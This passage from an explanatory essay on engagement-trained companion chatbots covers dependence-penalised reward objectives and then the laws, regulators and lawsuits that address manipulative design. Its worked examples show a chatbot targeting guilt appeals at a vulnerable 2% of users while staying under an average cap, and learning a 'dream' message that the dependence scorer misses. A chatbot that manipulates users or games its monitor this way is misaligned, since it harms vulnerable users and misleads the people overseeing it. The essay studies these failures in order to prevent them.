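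$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[e(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[d(x,y)] \le c$$

Here $e$ is the engagement reward, $d$ is a score for how much a reply encourages dependence, and $c$ is the highest average the company will accept. To train on this, engineers usually turn the cap into a penalty:

$$r_\lambda(x,y) = e(x,y) - \lambda\, d(x,y), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\bar{d} - c)\big)$$

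$\lambda$ is the penalty for each unit of dependence. After each round of training, the company compares the average score $\bar{d}$ with the cap, then raises $\lambda$ if the average is above the cap and lowers it if the average is below. The step size $\eta$ sets how fast $\lambda$ changes. The KL penalty still applies as before.

In this example, a user says goodnight and the chatbot has three possible replies, with invented scores. The plain goodnight and the guilt appeal each have the same chance of getting an answer as they did in the earlier farewell example.

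| Reply | Engagement $e$ | Dependence $d$ | Reward at λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain goodnight | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | **0.10** |
| Cliffhanger | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.30 | **0.20** | 0.00 |
| Guilt appeal | 0.35 | 0.6 | **0.35** | 0.05 | −0.55 |

With no penalty, the guilt appeal scores highest. The cliffhanger scores highest when $\lambda$ is between 0.125 and 1, and the plain goodnight does when $\lambda$ is above 1. If the cap is 0.1, $\lambda$ settles at 1, where the cliffhanger and the plain goodnight score equally, and the chatbot uses each half the time. The cap removes the worst tactic first and still allows some suspense.

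However, an average can hide harm to a few users. Suppose that 2% of users are so afraid of upsetting the character that 90% of them answer a guilt appeal. For them, a guilt appeal is worth $0.9 - 0.6 = 0.3$ even at a price of 1, more than either alternative, so the best policy under the cap sends them one every night. These appeals add only 0.012 to the average, and the chatbot stays within the cap by using slightly fewer cliffhangers with everyone else. The cap therefore steers the harm towards the users most likely to answer guilt appeals, much as Williams and colleagues' chatbot learned to target a vulnerable 2%.

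A cap for each user would prevent this, as would a cap on the average among the most affected 5%. In this example, that average would be at least 0.24, well over the limit.

### When the score misses a tactic

The cap also works only if the score covers every tactic. Suppose the chatbot sometimes says goodnight and mentions that it dreamed about the user. This message gets a reply 25% of the time and, if repeated, encourages enough dependence to deserve a score of 0.5. But the scorer checks only for pleading and guilt, so it gives the message 0.

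The reward for this reply is 0.25 at every value of $\lambda$. It beats the other three once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.25, and raising $\lambda$ further never brings back the plain goodnight. The company's dashboard then shows zero dependence, but raising the penalty past that point has replaced a cliffhanger that did little actual harm (0.2) with a line that does much more (0.5).

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would make the change less abrupt. If the reference model uses each of the three tactics 2% of the time and $\beta = 0.05$, training without a dependence penalty produces guilt appeals at 55% of goodbyes and dream lines at 7%. With $\lambda = 1.5$, guilt appeals almost vanish but dream lines rise to 30%. Users are better off than with no penalty, but by much less than the score indicates.

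Existing detectors would miss some tactics, as Nguyen and colleagues' tests showed. A company using such a score should have people read the replies that training has made more common, and retrain the detector when they find a new tactic. It should also ask a sample of users directly about dependence. If the automated score falls while users' answers stay the same, the chatbot has probably learned tactics that the detector misses.

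### Limits that users set

Users could decide some of this for themselves. Suppose that on a Sunday afternoon Ilse's author tells the app to wrap up by midnight on work nights. The reward could then count engagement only before that time:

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + e(x,y)\cdot \mathbf{1}[t < L_u]$$

where $q$ is the quality of the writing, $t$ is the time, $L_u$ is the user's limit, and the last factor is 1 before the limit and 0 after it. Say a closing scene has quality 0.6 and engagement 0.1, and a cliffhanger has 0.5 and 0.3. Before midnight the cliffhanger wins by 0.8 to 0.7. Afterwards the closing scene wins by 0.6 to 0.5. If the user asks for another chapter anyway, the chatbot can write it, but it has no incentive to tempt them.

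*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, November 2025) explains why a stated limit deserves weight.

The paper distinguishes between serving what a person wants now and what they want to want. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to quit. It lists misaligned objectives, such as engagement metrics, among the likely causes of harmful behaviour in companions, but presents its causal claims as hypotheses. It also notes that a relationship with a companion has no natural end. Some Tamagotchis, the digital pets of the 1990s, grew up, found a partner and left home, and a user could similarly choose a story that is meant to finish.

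*Relic and Gumi* (Verì, 2026) describes a whole system built with this kind of control. Gumi is a companion with her own personality and daily life, and Relic is the software that governs what she may remember and when she may write. Gumi asks before remembering something personal, and the user can correct, pause or delete the memory. When a check-in is due, the system may send nothing, and by default an unanswered follow-up expires after one attempt. A reward based on replies could never favour sending nothing, because an unsent message can't get a reply.

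Verì treats maximising engagement as a failure, but did not train Gumi with any reward. Only two adults tried Gumi, for about a month, and one of them was Verì. Nothing triggered the safeguard that would have suspended Gumi at signs of dependency, so the pilot can't show whether the safeguard works. The other participant answered 3 of 14 check-in prompts. An engagement reward would count the eleven unanswered prompts as failures, even though the participant may have been busy.

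User-set limits have their own weaknesses. *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 106 papers, recommends that an agent's memory store users' goals and values as well as their past actions. But one study it cites found that the preferences people state at the start of a session often differ from what they then do, and drift over time, so a limit may be out of date within months. A chatbot could also talk someone into lifting the limit just before it takes effect. An app could address both problems by asking users every few months whether the limit still suits them and by delaying any change until the next day. Many people will never set a limit, so the default still matters.

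### Whose idea of well-being?

People disagree about what makes a life go well, and a company that trains a chatbot for well-being has to take some position. Anderson and colleagues don't commit to one philosophical theory, but they argue that momentary pleasure is an incomplete target under many theories, since an athlete can be in pain and proud of it. They admit that even an optional well-being mode can steer people through its defaults and labels.

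A company can stop rewarding guilt appeals without a complete theory of users' interests. Rewarding support for human ties is more contentious, because some users prefer their companion to the people available to them. It therefore seems better to penalise a chatbot for discouraging human contact than to reward it for recommending such contact. Users can then see friends without the chatbot acting jealous, or spend an evening with a character without being lectured about seeing other people.

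Outcomes that take months to appear are too slow to guide each training run, but a company can still use them to test a faster measure, such as a rubric for scoring replies. Once or twice a year, it could check whether users who get more of the replies its rubric favours also report better outcomes.

### Distress and privacy

A chatbot trained to avoid making users dependent might become cold towards people who need it. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, people were most likely to feel worse after saying goodbye to the coldest version. Askell and Carlsmith write that an unhelpful reply is never automatically safe. Training should therefore penalize a chatbot for pressuring users, not for being warm.

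The goodbye rubric also needs an exception. If someone has just written about suicide and then says goodnight, a cheerful farewell would be a terrible reply, and asking whether they are safe is not manipulation. A chatbot could overuse this exception by treating everyone as at risk, so the company would need to check how often the chatbot uses it.

Asking people about loneliness and dependence creates intimate records. Anderson and colleagues want follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. A cap on average dependence makes this easier, because a company can estimate the average and train its scorer from a consenting sample. A cap for each user requires much more monitoring, so protecting the most vulnerable people conflicts with leaving them unmonitored.

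Where such scores exist, the chatbot should not be able to use them to choose which users to target. In Verì's design, signs of dependency go to a researcher, and Gumi receives only an instruction, such as to write less often. This keeps the dependency label out of Gumi's memory, but another person may read about the user's private life.

### What restraint might cost

Training a chatbot not to pressure users to stay is likely to cost an advertising business more than a subscription business. Character.AI earned about $2.5 million from advertising in August 2026. If this change cut the time people spent there by 10%, and advertising revenue fell in proportion, the company would lose about $250,000 a month, or 5% of its revenue. It would save some money on computing because it would generate fewer replies. An app that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing directly from an extra hour of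 chat, but it needs users to renew.

Some restraint may help companies keep users. In Chai's test, training to avoid retries raised retention more than training to prolong conversations did, and people in De Freitas and colleagues' study said that the crudest goodbye messages would make them more likely to quit an app.

The hardest tactics for companies to give up are those that work without putting users off, such as saying there is "one more thing". A company that drops this line may lose users' time to a competitor that keeps it, and users can't reward a company for leaving out a tactic they never notice. Anderson and colleagues propose that providers disclose what each mode optimises for, which would at least let users choose an app because it avoids such tactics.

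## What do laws and regulators require of companion chatbots?

A law could make every company give up an effective tactic at once, so none would lose users to a competitor that kept it. So far, most laws on companion chatbots deal with disclosure, age and suicide risk. Several US states have also banned particular ways of keeping minors engaged, but the bans in Washington, Oregon and New York mainly restrict what the chatbot writes, so a company can still train it to maximise engagement.

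### Notices and crisis protocols

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243, 2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled, and must have a protocol for responding to users' suicidal thoughts. For users they know are minors, operators must also suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

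SB 243 does not address model training. A company could reward its model for every extra message from a 14-year-old and still comply by showing the break reminder on time. An earlier version of the bill required regular third-party audits, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, but the final text does not require them.

New York's first companion chatbot law, passed in 2025, protects adults as well as minors, but it also covers only disclosure and crisis response. It requires a crisis protocol (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1701*, 2026) and a notice to users, at the start and every three hours, that they are "not communicating with a human" (Counsel Stack, *New York § 1702*, 2026).

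Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report for Virginia's legislature by its Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS). The KIDS Act, which had passed the House, would require crisis resources and break reminders for minors. The GUARD Act would bar minors from using AI companions and require companion apps to verify ages. The SAFE BOTs Act would order a four-year study of chatbots and minors' mental health, and stop states from passing laws on the same matters. As JCOTS summarises them, none of these bills restricts what a company trains its chatbot to do.

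### State bans on manipulative engagement

Some states have gone further for minors. Most state chatbot proposals limit unpredictable rewards and manipulative design, according to JCOTS. Washington, Oregon and New York have detailed versions of these limits, which take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Bob Ferguson signed Washington's bill on 24 March 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*. Its central duty, quoted by Mayer Brown (2026), is to take reasonable measures against manipulative techniques that cause the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". The House-passed version, the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), listed eight examples, including excessive praise meant to foster attachment, simulated loneliness when the user wants to leave, and requests for purchases presented as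 necessary to keep the relationship going.

The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) comes closest to a rule about objectives. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from giving minors rewards or affirmations "with the purpose of reinforcing behavior or maximizing the time" they spend with it. "Rewards" here means things given to the user, such as praise or a prize, not the score used to train the model. But training a chatbot to increase session length would be good evidence of the company's purpose. Another clause bars simulated distress and other attempts to arouse guilt or sympathy when a minor tries to end a conversation, use the companion less, or delete an account.

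To count as a companion under Oregon's law, a system must remember the user, sustain a personal dialogue and ask unprompted questions about emotional topics. An app that did the first two but never asked such questions would apparently fall outside the law, even if it sent pleading messages when users said goodbye.

New York's second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), bars twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature, including flattery and emotional appeals. It covers any generative AI that holds an ongoing conversation, including general assistants. One clause covers outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". This clause restricts outputs rather than training, and only outputs that override a guardrail, so a company could still train for longer sessions as long as its guardrails held.

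The three laws would treat a chatbot's replies to a 15-year-old's goodbye differently. The table gives a plain reading of the texts, using the House version for Washington. No court has yet interpreted these laws.

| Reply | Washington | Oregon | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll be so lonely without you" | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| "Before you go, there's one more thing" | Arguable | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
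| An unprompted question about the user's feelings | Probably allowed | Probably allowed | Barred |

Replying to a goodbye with "One more thing" kept people talking longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. These laws are less likely to cover this tactic than a guilt appeal, because it arouses curiosity and their clauses on goodbyes concern distress and guilt.

New York's law also bans many things that have little to do with manipulation. A chatbot may not suggest to a minor that it is a fictional character who is human or has human emotions, so it could not play Maren the smuggler captain for a 17-year-old who only wanted an adventure story. It also may not use information about a minor's health from an earlier session. Read literally, this means a chatbot could not take into account suicidal thoughts that a minor had mentioned the day before.

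Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, said several of the law's categories are broad or undefined, which leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Jim Steyer, who runs the advocacy group Common Sense Media, called the law the country's strongest AI safety bill for children.

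### The FTC, the EU and China

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they evaluate the safety of chatbots that act as companions and how they make money from user engagement. To answer the second question honestly, a company might have to say which measures of engagement it tries to raise, so the question is more closely related to the training objective than the notices that state chatbot laws require. But the inquiry is a study and doesn't limit what companies may reward in training.

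The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, and the ban protects adults too. It covers "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" that have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting a person's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision. Because either is enough, a regulator need not prove that the company intended the distortion, but must still show that the technique was purposefully manipulative or deceptive.

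The technique must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to, so training for engagement is not banned in itself. A guilt appeal that delays someone by a minute would hardly qualify, but a pattern that deprived a vulnerable person of sleep for months might.

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on human-like interactive AI. The draft barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required an easy way to leave and a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Under this wording, a company that trained on session length could still argue that its goal was entertainment and that any dependence was a side effect. Companies are bound by the wording of the final rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, rather than by the draft.

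### The Character.AI lawsuits

Courts came close to examining the design of a companion chatbot in the lawsuits against Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the company had designed its characters to seem human and to keep children hooked, and had released them without adequate safeguards.

In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The ruling did not decide whether the design was defective, because a court assumes at that stage that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

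In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and several other families' cases. So no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the boy's death, and no trial revealed what the company had trained its models to maximise.

Kentucky sued Character.AI the same month, alleging that it used addictive design loops to hook minors, and Pennsylvania sued the company in May over a character that posed as a psychiatrist. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to children and deception of adults. Arguments about addictive design can succeed at trial. JCOTS cites a California case in which Meta and YouTube were found liable for such design, although that case concerned social media.

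Character.AI had already removed minors from open-ended chat in late 2025. According to JCOTS, minors' accounts also run on a separate, more conservative model. These measures protect minors if the company identifies them correctly, but they don't change how it trains the model adults use. Teenagers may also switch to other chatbots. In a British survey of 13- to 17-year-olds who use AI companions, 78% named ChatGPT as their preferred one.

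### Regulating design instead of content

JCOTS recommends that Virginia regulate design features rather than content, which might work better for problems such as guilt appeals. A content filter would find nothing to flag in "I'll miss you," which is harmless in a story but becomes a problem when an app sends it every time someone tries to leave.

The commission's report also argues that the risky features are common to all chatbots built on language models, so a law limited to "companions" would miss most use of chatbots for emotional support. It cites a UK finding that only 5% of people who turned to AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship. It also cites a test of simulated adolescent crises in which companion apps responded appropriately 22% of the time, compared with more than 80% for general assistants. Together, these findings are a reason to cover every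 chatbot but check companion apps first.

For all users, JCOTS suggests break reminders every two hours, a summary of time spent, and a ban on designs that make leaving harder than staying. By default, chatbots would limit sycophancy and not simulate empathy, but users could opt in to more of either.

JCOTS concedes there is little evidence that particular design features cause harm across the population. It recommends acting anyway because some individuals have suffered extreme harm and companies control the data that would settle the question. This argument is stronger for measures with few drawbacks, such as an easy exit, than for making every chatbot impersonal by default. The report's options include risk assessments and incident reports, but none would require a company to disclose the reward it uses to train its chatbot.

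### Proving what a company trained for

A regulator can test a chatbot's outputs without the company's help. For example, it could open accounts as 15-year-olds and repeat De Freitas and colleagues' farewell test. The accounts would have to be recognisable as belonging to minors, because the bans in Washington, Oregon and New York protect only minors. In Washington and Oregon, a few bad replies wouldn't be enough to prove a violation, because the law requires companies to take reasonable measures. New York's ban has no such qualification and allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation.

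Oregon's clause on maximising time is harder to enforce because it depends on purpose. Suppose a companion praises a teenager lavishly at every login. The company may have trained it on session length, or a user may have written an affectionate character, and the transcripts could look the same. To tell these apart, an investigator would need

- the reward definition, including any rule that counts another message as success,
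- the instructions to annotators,
- the A/B results and the reasons for releasing each version, since releases can favour engagement even if the reward does not, and
- saved copies of the model from before and after the training in question.

A test based on purpose also penalises openness. An investigator could quote Meta's published aim of raising engagement, but would have only the outputs to examine if a company disclosed nothing. Requiring companies to keep training records would reduce the advantage of disclosing nothing.

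The reports required by existing laws reveal little about what companies reward in training. SB 243's annual reports, due from July 2027, "shall include only" crisis referrals and suicide protocols. Oregon's reports cover much the same topics. New York's attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data, but this remedy doesn't depend on what the company rewarded.

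California may achieve more by requiring audits. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) describes a law signed on 10 September 2026 that limits minors' time with chatbots and requires safety plans and alerts to parents about threats of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law. According to Levy, legislation that Governor Gavin Newsom signed that month also requires developers to assess risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and undergo an independent audit. An auditor could check whether engagement had outweighed safety by examining the reward and the launch results, but not from policies and sample conversations alone.

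Otherwise, the evidence must come from an investigation or a lawsuit, in which a court can order a company to hand over internal documents. JCOTS notes that much of what the public knows about social media companies' safety records comes from lawsuits, whistleblowers and journalists. It also warns that state attorneys general often lack resources, and that Virginia has no agency with the technical expertise to oversee such a law.

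### Speech, privacy and adult choice

Companies may argue that a chatbot's replies are speech protected by the First Amendment, and that users have a right to hear them. New York's ban on outputs framed as personal opinions looks particularly vulnerable to this argument because it restricts what the chatbot writes. A rule against rewarding longer sessions should be easier to defend because it doesn't prohibit particular statements, although a company could argue that choosing what to train for is an editorial decision. The Florida judge's ruling didn't settle the First Amendment question. In August 2026, JCOTS thought it was too early to say whether anyone would challenge the state laws on these grounds.

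Age limits create a privacy problem for adults, who have to prove that they are not children. Under New York's law, an operator can't rely on a user's claim to be an adult. The operator must offer more than one way to check, including at least one that needs no government ID or keeps the user anonymous to the operator, and must delete the information immediately afterwards. These safeguards reduce the risk, but someone who wants to talk privately about their marriage may still not want to take the check. Giving regulators training records raises a similar concern because the records include intimate conversations. Reward definitions, annotator instructions and aggregate test results reveal much less about individuals, so an investigator could start with those.

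One objection to these laws is that adults should be free to decide for themselves what a healthy relationship with a chatbot looks like. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, observes that these bills in many ways "seek to regulate loneliness". The bans in Washington, Oregon and New York largely avoid this objection by covering only minors, but this leaves lonely adults with no protection from guilt appeals beyond general consumer law.

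JCOTS's proposal to let adults opt in to intimate features would protect more people without banning those features, but adults would have to ask for what they may have downloaded the app to get. A narrower rule could forbid companies to reward a chatbot for delaying users who have said goodbye, while still letting adults create a jealous character if they enjoy one.
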